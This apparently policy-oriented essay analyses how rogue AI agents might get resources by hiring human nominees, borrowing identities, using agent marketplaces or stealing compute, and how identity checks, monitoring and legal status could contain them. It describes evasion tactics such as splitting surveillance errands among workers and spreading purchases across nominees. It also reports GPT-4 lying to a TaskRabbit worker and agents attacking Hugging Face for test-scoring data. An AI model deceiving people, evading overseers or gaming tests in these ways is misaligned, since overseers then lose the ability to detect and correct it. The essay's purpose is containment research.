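These are offers, so they don't show what anybody accepted. The exchange registrations also seem meant to collect referral bonuses, and the worker may have kept the account. Still, a K of $50 or $150 looks realistic for an agent that can find a willing stranger. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the clearest abuse to people using the site, some of them through software, and have only suggestive evidence that agents acted beyond their instructions.

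An agent can also use hiring to take on someone's identity without their consent. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of tasks asked the worker for proof of identity and 24% required the use of an outside account. An agent could advertise an innocent-looking job, collect identity documents from the people who responded, and use them to sign up elsewhere.

### What the North Korean cases show

The best evidence on how nominees perform over a long period comes from a scheme run by humans. North Korea's government has thousands of skilled programmers who take remote jobs with foreign companies under other people's names. The US Justice Department estimates that together they earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

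Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, helped such workers get jobs at 309 American companies, using the stolen identities of 68 Americans. The scheme brought in more than $17 million over about three years. She received the workers' company laptops at her home, where the FBI found more than 90 of them in October 2023. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Other helpers lent their own identities to overseas workers. Three American men pleaded guilty to this in November 2025, and two of them had also taken employers' drug tests in the workers' place. One man, who was in the US Army at the time, received at least $51,397, and the others received about $3,450 and $4,500. Employers paid roughly $1.28 million in salaries, so the three men's share was about 5%. A 5% fee is a minor expense for an AI agent with steady work, but it might be the whole profit of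 one that barely breaks even.

Identity checks during hiring mostly failed in these cases because the names and documents belonged to real people. KnowBe4, a security company, interviewed one North Korean applicant four times by video in 2024 and ran a background check, which he passed. It caught him when his new laptop began loading malicious software. In a Justice Department case in Georgia, workers stole more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two employers, which gave the employers an obvious reason to look at them more closely. A worker who did the job and stole nothing was much harder to notice, and an AI agent that did the same would be too.

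A helper who serves dozens of workers can also expose all of them. The search of Chapman's home gave investigators a link to jobs at hundreds of companies. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who pleaded guilty in 2025, managed as many as 871 identities and supplied accounts on American freelance platforms. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected sites like Chapman's in 16 states. To avoid this risk, an agent needs many separate nominees and has to find, pay and trust each of them.

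North Korean programmers have two advantages over an AI. They can appear on camera, while an AI needs a convincing fake video or a hired stand-in like the one in the table, and they have a government to recruit helpers for them. But prosecutors can describe only the schemes they have found, so the cases probably make nominees look less reliable than they are.

### Upwork's accounts

Agents are also gaining access to Upwork, a much larger and more established freelance market than RentAHuman. *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the integration, which Upwork announced on 2 November 2026. An assistant that can't do a job, or needs a human to check its work, may soon be able to look for a freelancer without the user leaving the conversation.

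Upwork's terms restrict unauthorised bots and forbid people to share or sell accounts. The company verifies freelancers with identity documents and sometimes a video call, but clients mainly need a working payment method. These rules make sense as protection against fraudulent freelancers, but a rogue agent that wants to hire somebody would sign up as a client. K may then be little more than the price of access to a payment card.

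An official connection to AI tools could still help Upwork. If a hire comes through an assistant signed in to a user's account, the company can trace the job to that user and hold somebody responsible. Honest agents would also have less reason to pose as people on the website, so any remaining automation there would be more suspicious. But an agent with a nominee's account could use the official route too, and would look like any other customer's assistant. Didenko's business depended on this weakness, since his customers used accounts registered to other people.

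### Agents that hire other agents

An agent may prefer to avoid humans entirely. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace on 30 June 2026 where agents hire and pay one another automatically. The marketplace builds on OKX's earlier technology that gives agents wallets and persistent identities. OKX expects the marketplace's customers to be cryptocurrency developers and people who run businesses alone.

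Since an agent can copy itself, it has little reason to hire another for ordinary thinking. It would gain more from hiring one that has something it can't copy, such as private data, an account in good standing, or a group of human workers. Quicknode displays the public record of an agent that seems to pass jobs on to human workers, since it has ratings for location scouting, human labelling and how quickly it pays. The record is kept under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent also scores 97 for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

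An intermediary agent weakens the checks that human hiring platforms run. If a rogue agent hires a second agent, and the second agent hires a person, the platform sees only the second agent's account. The person may never learn that the second agent was working for another client.

Reputation records don't solve this problem. They can show a buyer that the agent using a particular key has done good work before, but not who owns the agent or who would pay for any damage. The CAPTCHA score comes from nine ratings by nine clients, but each client is a wallet address, and one person or agent can create nine wallets. A persistent identity on OKX's marketplace also leaves the owner unknown unless OKX ties it to a verified owner. OKX could do that, because an exchange already has to identify many of its customers.

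A good reputation gives an agent something to lose if a marketplace bans it. *Diagon* (2026) describes an experimental market that could measure how much this matters. Agents see a client's reputation before bidding for its work, and when nobody bids on a task, the reward rises until somebody accepts. However, the market forbids agents to carry out their own tasks, so it can't show when an agent would rather do a task itself than hire another agent.

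### The hired human as a witness

People who work for an agent can notice things that payment records don't show. The most famous example is in OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4. During a test by the Alignment Research Center, the model messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Researchers had told the model to reason aloud, and it reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot. It claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer to the CAPTCHA.

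Humans arranged much of the episode. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which had no browser. The same evaluation found that the model was ineffective at autonomous replication. So the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 could hire people independently. It does show that a worker can suspect the truth, ask directly, and still accept a lie, and current agents write far more convincing lies than GPT-4 did.

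Agents can still reveal that they are AIs by how they behave. When the WIRED reporter hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers for an AI start-up, the agent that had offered it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. He found this unpleasant and wrote about it. But workers on a website that advertises AI clients have no reason to report a client just for being an AI.

A worker is more likely to object to the job itself, but an agent can make that harder by splitting the job among several people. JURIST describes an agent collecting information on somebody's daily routine. It pays one person to note when the target leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph an address the target visits in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent has information about all three.

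Splitting has a cost that this example leaves out, because every extra worker is another possible witness. If each of n workers independently has a chance w of reporting the job, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − w)^n.

Suppose one person doing the whole job would report it 30% of the time. If ten workers each have a 2% chance of reporting their part, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 40%. Splitting the job into ten parts lowers the agent's risk of being reported only if each worker's chance of reporting falls below about 3.5%. That seems achievable for errands as dull as the ones in JURIST's example, and the police wouldn't learn much from a report about a parked car.

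The agent also needs every errand to be completed. If each has an 80% chance of success, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. The agent can advertise the failed errands again, but it loses time and leaves more records. On a platform where clients fill only a few per cent of places, failed errands may hold an agent back more than the risk that a worker becomes suspicious.

Lending a name is harder to disguise as something else. A nominee may not know that the customer is an AI, but usually knows somebody else is using the account. Nominees are therefore the best-informed witnesses an agent creates, but also the least likely to talk, since they may have committed a crime themselves. Prosecutors could change that by promising leniency to nominees who come forward early.

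A platform can see every listing from an account, so it is better placed than any worker to work out how separate errands fit together. In February, one account connected through a software channel had posted 20 listings under three display names, typically 28 seconds apart. Mehta and Deshkumar also found 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles. An agent could reword its errands and spread them over several accounts, but the payments might still link those accounts.

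Simple screening would catch careless clients too. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that look for signs such as requests to create accounts, instructions to move the conversation to another app, or very low pay for a very large number of workers. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one of them wrongly. They are probably less accurate than this suggests, because the pair wrote them after studying the same listings, and their six categories of abuse contain only about 35 cases, not the 51 counted as correctly flagged. The rules also rely on suspicious wording, so they would stop a listing that asks for a verified bank account but not one that asks somebody to photograph a parked car.

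## Do checks contain an AI or send it elsewhere?

A check on purchases contains an agent only if the agent gives up when it can't buy something, rather than making or taking it. The outcome depends partly on how much each chokepoint covers and how easily an agent can get around it. The table compares the three chokepoints, and its entries are judgements based on how each one works now.

| | Cloud and model providers | Payment systems | Hiring platforms |
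|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents that rent computing power or pay for a model | Nearly all paid purchases, but nothing an agent makes, takes or gets free | Only agents that need a person |
| Available substitutes | Small clouds, open-weight models, other people's machines | Stablecoin wallets, nominees' cards, stolen credits | Other platforms, direct contact, agents that hire people |
| Information gained | Usage records from a cloud, every request from a model provider | Who paid whom and how much, but rarely why | The job description, and a worker who may talk |
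| Speed of refusal | Immediate, and it can stop the agent itself | Seconds for a card, often much longer for a token freeze | Before hiring if the platform screens listings |
| Cost to ordinary users | Identity checks, less privacy | Declined payments, frozen money | Delays, rejected listings, more requests for documents |

Cloud and model providers have the strongest position because an agent needs computing power constantly and stops without it. Payment companies handle more kinds of purchase but learn less about each one. Hiring platforms cover the fewest agents, but they affect the other two chokepoints because a nominee hired for $50 can pass an identity check at a cloud company or a bank.

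### Twenty chances to notice

An agent that buys regularly gives its suppliers many chances to notice it, and small chances add up, as they do when it hires workers who might report a job. If each of 20 purchases has an independent 5% chance of exposing the agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A check that misses 19 out of 20 agents on each purchase can therefore catch most of them eventually, as long as the result of each check is independent of the others.

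The checks are no longer independent when an agent buys through a nominee or an accepted false identity. Suppose the 5% is the chance that a supplier spots a forged passport. If the first supplier accepts it, the next one probably will too, because it is looking at the same passport and may use the same verification company. In the extreme case where every supplier reaches the same verdict, the chance of detection over 20 purchases is still only 5%. If the agent spreads the purchases over four separate identities, the chance of detection rises to 19%.

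Even a crude fabrication can pass several checks. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store for about $1,000. Separately, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until researchers read the logs afterwards.

Relying on one identity also has a drawback for the agent. On average, suppliers expose one purchase in 20 whether or not their checks are independent. If the checks are independent, the agent will probably lose at least one of its 20 accounts but keep most of them. When a single nominee is behind every account, the agent will probably lose none, but it has a 5% chance of losing all 20 together.

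Suppliers can restore some independence between their checks by examining different things. A bank might examine spending, a host network traffic, and a hired worker the job description. A convincing fake passport would not help an agent pass any of these checks, but an agent that behaves like an ordinary customer might still pass them all.

### False alarms

Testing customers more often also wrongly flags more honest ones, even if the test is very accurate. For example, rogue agents might hold 100 of a cloud company's million accounts. A test that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 rogue accounts and 9,999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

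Reviewing the 10,098 flagged accounts at half an hour each takes about 5,000 hours. If reviewers cost $40 an hour, the company spends roughly $2,000 for each agent it finds. A small cloud provider may not be willing to spend that much to catch agents that pay their bills.

A second test with the same accuracy, applied only to flagged accounts, would leave 98 agents and about 100 honest customers. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first, which usually means collecting different information. The company might read the requests customers send to a model or ask for a video call. It would have to examine roughly 10,000 honest customers more closely to find 100 agents.

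The tests will also wrongly flag some honest customers more often than others. Somebody who runs automated jobs through the night, pays from another country, or has no passport may look suspicious to several suppliers at once. If false alarms were independent, 20 tests with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 18% of honest customers at least once. Because errors will tend to overlap, the tests will probably flag fewer people than that but flag some of them repeatedly, and those people could lose access to servers, payments and work at the same time.

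The false-alarm rate may rise as more people use agents. A test that flags software buying servers at three in the morning worked better when few honest customers used software this way.

### Slowing copies without stopping them

A check that misses some agents can still limit how many there are. Qu and colleagues model a population of agents that survives while its rate of copying (λ_spawn) exceeds its rate of removal (λ_takedown). They conclude that central control by cloud companies or governments "affects prevalence, not existence".

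An identity check can slow copying by making each new copy more expensive. Suppose each copy has $30 a week left after expenses and spends all of it on making more copies. A new copy costs $50 to set up, plus K to get past the check, so each copy can start 30/(50 + K) new ones a week. That is 0.30 when K is $50 and 0.086 when K is $300. The table shows how the population changes at two rates of removal.

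| Cost of passing the check (K) | 5% of copies removed each week | 10% of copies removed each week |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Doubles about every 3 weeks | Doubles about every 3.5 weeks |
| $300 | Doubles about every 19 weeks | Halves about every 48 weeks |

The strict check greatly slows growth in both columns but reverses it only when removal is also faster. Doubling the rate of removal makes little difference while the check is weak, because copies are so easy to replace.

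The condition describes what happens on average, and a small population can die out by chance even when it should grow. In the standard model of random births and deaths, a single copy's line dies out with probability λ_takedown/λ_spawn, provided λ_takedown is the smaller rate. That probability is 58% with a K of $300 and 5% removal, and 17% with a K of $50. Even with the strict check, a population of five copies has only a 7% chance of dying out. Checks therefore help most while a rogue agent has few copies.

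Both calculations assume that an agent pays for access to every new machine. Suppose the agents in the shrinking population also learn to break into computers, and each copy takes over one new machine every 20 weeks on average. That adds 0.05 per week to the rate at which each copy produces new ones. If stolen machines last as long as rented ones, the population grows again, doubling about every 19 weeks. Raising K further can't stop this growth, because K doesn't apply to stolen machines. A check on purchases can end a population only if overseers remove copies faster than the agents can start them without buying anything.

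Qu and colleagues also argue that rare agents could do disproportionate damage, as early malware did. But with fewer agents, investigators have more time for each one, and the agents have fewer chances to find a new source of income.

### Controls that buy time

Some of the costs that hold agents back will fall over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines how falling costs affect attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy people and groups. In the model, each of these actors compares the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. More actors then want it than the authorities will tolerate, and enforcement may eventually cost more than the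 authorities can sustain.

Suppose a capability costs $100,000 to reproduce, the cost halves every year, and a group is willing to pay $25,000. The group can afford it after two years. An export control that doubles the cost extends the wait from two years to three. After that, the control no longer keeps this group out, even though the policy hasn't been weakened.

Sytsma lists cloud access rules alongside export controls as tools that provide a limited period of this kind. Governments can lengthen it by choosing enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. Failure is not inevitable in this framework, because it requires three conditions to hold at once and policy can influence two of them. Sytsma recommends using the time gained to control the inputs that turn a capability into a particular harm, since these may stay scarce after the models become easy to get.

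The argument is about human actors, but parts of it apply well to AI. Cheaper models and chips lower a rogue agent's running costs, and each new copy is another agent for investigators to find. The advice to protect scarce inputs also applies to an AI that can write its own code but still needs a laboratory, a warehouse or a person with a bank account.

Other parts fit less well. A human group that can't afford a capability can spend its money on something else, but an agent that can't afford a server may stop running, so it may try harder to find another way. Agents could also double in number every few weeks, which human groups don't do. Sytsma's actors acquire a capability, whereas a rogue agent already has its abilities and needs resources to keep using them.

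The cost of passing an identity check may also fall more slowly than the cost of a model, because faster chips don't make it cheaper to hire people as nominees. If the control in the example added a flat $30,000 instead of doubling the cost, the group with $25,000 could never afford the capability, however cheap the technology became. But an agent's income may rise as models improve, and a larger market in nominees could lower K. A check that costs $300 to pass would then exclude fewer agents each year.

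### Looking for public traces

Overseers can look for agents themselves instead of relying on the supplier at each chokepoint to notice them. Bollinger and colleagues propose using *open-source intelligence*, the analysis of information that outsiders can obtain legally, to find AI systems that have escaped human control. They interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 kinds of trace by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Four of these kinds directly concern how agents obtain or use resources.

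| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies appearing on new machines | Low, but high with regulators' access to data | High |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

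Investigators could look for these traces in records of where domain names have pointed, public logs of websites' security certificates, and information about who hosts a server. An independent group could combine such records across many suppliers, whereas a cloud company sees only its own customers. Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that doesn't depend on AI companies for money.

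They have most confidence in the first trace. An agent that relies on one of the best closed models has to send its reasoning through a few providers. But the experts warned that a rogue agent's traffic is hard to tell from legitimate automated traffic. False alarms are therefore at least as serious a problem here as for a cloud company, because an outsider knows less about each account. An agent running an open-weight model on a machine it controls leaves almost no external traces.

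The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming, such as deceiving a user or getting around a safeguard, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. The transcripts record what models wrote and did while working for somebody, whereas a rogue agent has no user to post its transcript.

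Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed loss of control to test their proposal on when they published it in June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face the following month would have been a hard test. The agents ran on OpenAI's models inside OpenAI's own tests, so their reasoning probably created no unusual traffic to an outside provider. Hugging Face detected them from its private security alerts. Public traces are more likely to reveal an agent that rents servers and pays for a model, so this method, too, works best on agents that buy what they need.

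### Restricting unidentified buyers

Governments could require suppliers to refuse any agent that has no identifiable person or company behind it. Qu and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as charges or delays for fully automated buyers and tests that distinguish humans from machines. A refusal rule would also affect human customers, because a supplier would have to check everyone to find out which customers are agents.

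Whether the rule reduces the number of agents running unnoticed depends on how closely suppliers were already watching. Suppose a strict check stops 40 agents from buying. As in the invented test results for route choice, 20 make what they need, 10 take it, and 10 stop or ask their users. Suppose also that in a month overseers would notice 20% of buyers, 2% of makers and 10% of takers.

The check reduces the number of agents that go unnoticed for the month from 32 of 40 to an average of 28.6, so it helps a little. But overseers now find one or two agents instead of eight, and there are ten new thefts. If overseers had been noticing 30% of buyers, 28 agents would have gone unnoticed without the check, and the check would have made matters slightly worse.

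These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example still suggests where restrictions make most sense. A host that rents servers to anonymous wallet holders and never looks at how they use them loses little information by turning away unidentified agents. A model provider that reads suspicious requests and closes accounts quickly could lose more by refusing such agents, because they may move to open-weight models that no provider monitors.

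Such a rule also affects the three kinds of buyer differently. Ordinary agents would mostly comply, since they have users who can identify themselves. An agent exceeding its instructions would usually pass, because its user is real. Rogue agents are the intended target, and those without a nominee would have to leave the market.

### A lawful way to trade

The opposite approach is to make buying easier for AIs, so that they have less reason to take what they need without paying. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the fullest argument for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose that the law let sufficiently capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. They worry about a future conflict between humanity and AIs with goals people don't share. They don't discuss server rentals by small rogue agents, but the incentives are similar.

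The starting point is a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to each side.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000, although both would prefer the 3,000 they could have had from peace. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because the winner of a war would leave the loser no court to sue in.

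Salib and Goldstein argue that small contracts can succeed where a treaty fails. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that deal. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have had by attacking at the start. Each side then does best to trade peacefully if the other does, though attacking is still the best response to an attack. Granting AIs rights also signals to them that humans intend to cooperate.

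In their view, a promise not to delete AIs would work less well than trade. The promise takes something from humans and gives them nothing back, so AIs would expect humans to break it. Trade benefits both sides, so both have a reason to continue it.

Their package of rights has limits that matter for containment. AIs would get no right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their activities private. The law could also require them to disclose information to regulators, record what they use computing power for, and hand over copies of the files that define them. A cloud company's usage records contain none of this. Courts could also take money from an AI that broke the rules or bar it from certain markets, which they could not do if the AI had no rights to lose.

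The calculation leaves out impatience, which can make attack the better choice. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. But if each future trade is worth 1% less to an AI than the one before, even an endless series of trades worth 3 each adds up to only 300, far below 5,000. Trade beats attack here only if the AI discounts each trade by less than 0.06%. In the appendix, where a trade is worth 4 and a successful attack 10, trade still beats attack if the AI discounts by almost 40%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much an AI could gain from one successful attack compared with one trade.

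An agent that might not exist next week has good reason to be impatient. If overseers remove 5% of agents every week, an agent that makes one trade a week can't value the whole series at more than 60. Legal protection would make agents more patient by making removal less likely. But overseers' ability to remove agents is part of containment, so the proposal has to give up some containment to make agents more patient.

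The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objects on these grounds. He called demands for AI rights "a huge mistake" because people would lose the right to shut AIs down, according to a Guardian interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, an essay that disagrees with him. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) had already argued that legal status doesn't include a right to roam freely, and that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanent harm. That argument answers the objection for an emergency shutdown but is less convincing for permanent deletion, since Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to sue over deliberate destruction.

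### When trade stops protecting people

Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by making it richer. Salib and Goldstein accept that this would happen under three conditions. The AI must already be powerful enough to threaten people but still have something to gain from them. It must be able to use its rights to become more powerful. And it must gain so much power that it no longer fears conflict or benefits from trade. To prevent this, they propose duties that forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence.

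Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, doubts that trade can protect people for long. A deal has to leave each side better off than if bargaining failed. If people would lose much of what they own when bargaining fails, they may accept a deal that leaves them poorer than they were before AI existed.

Mohseni's model gives an exact limit. Let θ be the fraction of its output that an AI could keep without human help, and let x_h be the share of all resources people need in order to be as well off as before AI. When the AI doesn't care about people, exchange can benefit both sides only if

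θ < 1 − x_h.

If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, people need a third of them, so x_h is 1/3. Exchange then works only while the AI would lose more than a third of its output without people. Once the AI needs no help, people have to be able to destroy more than a third of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful to AIs for longer than many others expect, because even an AI that is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to people.

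This disagreement matters less for the rogue agents that could exist now. They depend entirely on chips, power stations and data centres that people run, so θ is close to zero for them. But Salib and Goldstein think rights make little difference for AIs this weak, because people can control them anyway. They would still grant rights early, mainly to show that humans will keep their side of the bargain.

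A narrower legal status might be enough for containment. Qu and colleagues consider making a self-sovereign agent subject to lawsuits, fines and court orders, and requiring it to carry insurance or post a bond. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as an adjustable set of obligations that could expose ownerless AIs to penalties. Qu and colleagues warn that developers might use an agent's legal status to avoid paying for the harm it does, so they would also keep the people who enable or profit from the agent liable.

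Another objection is that legal status would help AIs gradually take over the economy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form called an "A-corp", answers that people would still vote and could limit an A-corp's size until it had a good record. This safeguard would work only if voters noticed the problem while they still had enough influence to act.

### Would lawful trade replace theft?

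An agent that can buy openly saves the cost of hiding, and one that owns something has more to lose by stealing. Suppose an agent already has access to a machine it isn't allowed to use, and the owner has a 2% chance of noticing each unit the agent takes. If the agent would lose $400 each time it was caught, taking 100 units would cost it $800 on average. Buying them secretly would cost $840: $300 for the identity check, $500 for the units and $40 for the risk of discovery. The agent would therefore take them. If a lawful route cut the identity check to $50 and removed the need to hide, buying would cost $550, and the agent would buy.

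An agent with only $100 to lose would still steal, because its expected loss from theft is only $200. A refundable bond of $500 would deter it by raising that expected loss to $1,200. But if the owner notices only 2 in 1,000 units, even the bonded agent's expected loss is just $120. Lawful trade therefore reduces theft only if owners also protect their machines.

Thompson's model of an AI that can trade or steal reaches a similar result. The AI trades if it expects people to punish theft, and people punish theft only when that costs them less than ignoring it. A company might spend a great deal to recover a stolen research computer but nothing to investigate $20 of missing server time. An AI that steals a little from many owners could go unpunished because no owner loses enough to make punishment worthwhile.

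Some things also aren't for sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly sought information on how OpenAI scored their test, and OpenAI wouldn't have sold it to them. A lawful market could give an agent another way to get computing power, but not secrets, restricted datasets or a better test score.

Easier buying could also help a population of agents grow. In the earlier example, cutting K from $300 to $50 shortened the doubling time from 19 weeks to 3. A lawful scheme would need to count copies, perhaps by requiring a separate registration and bond for each one. A $500 bond would slow copying more than a $300 identity check does. But the requirement would be hard to enforce on a machine nobody inspects, so an agent might register one copy to do the buying and run others in secret.

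The agents with the most to hide would be the least likely to register. An agent whose overseers want to delete it gains nothing by telling them where it is, unless the law promises to let it keep running. Governments would probably not promise that to an agent that had escaped from a laboratory or committed fraud.

Registration could still make restrictions on unregistered accounts more accurate. Suppose 900,000 of the million accounts in the false-alarm example belong to customers and agents that have registered by proving who is responsible for them, and all 100 rogue agents are among the other 100,000. Testing only the unregistered accounts would still catch 99 rogue agents, but would wrongly flag about 1,000 honest customers instead of 10,000. If half of the rogue agents had registered through nominees, the test would catch only about 50, so suppliers would have to keep checking some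 registered accounts too.
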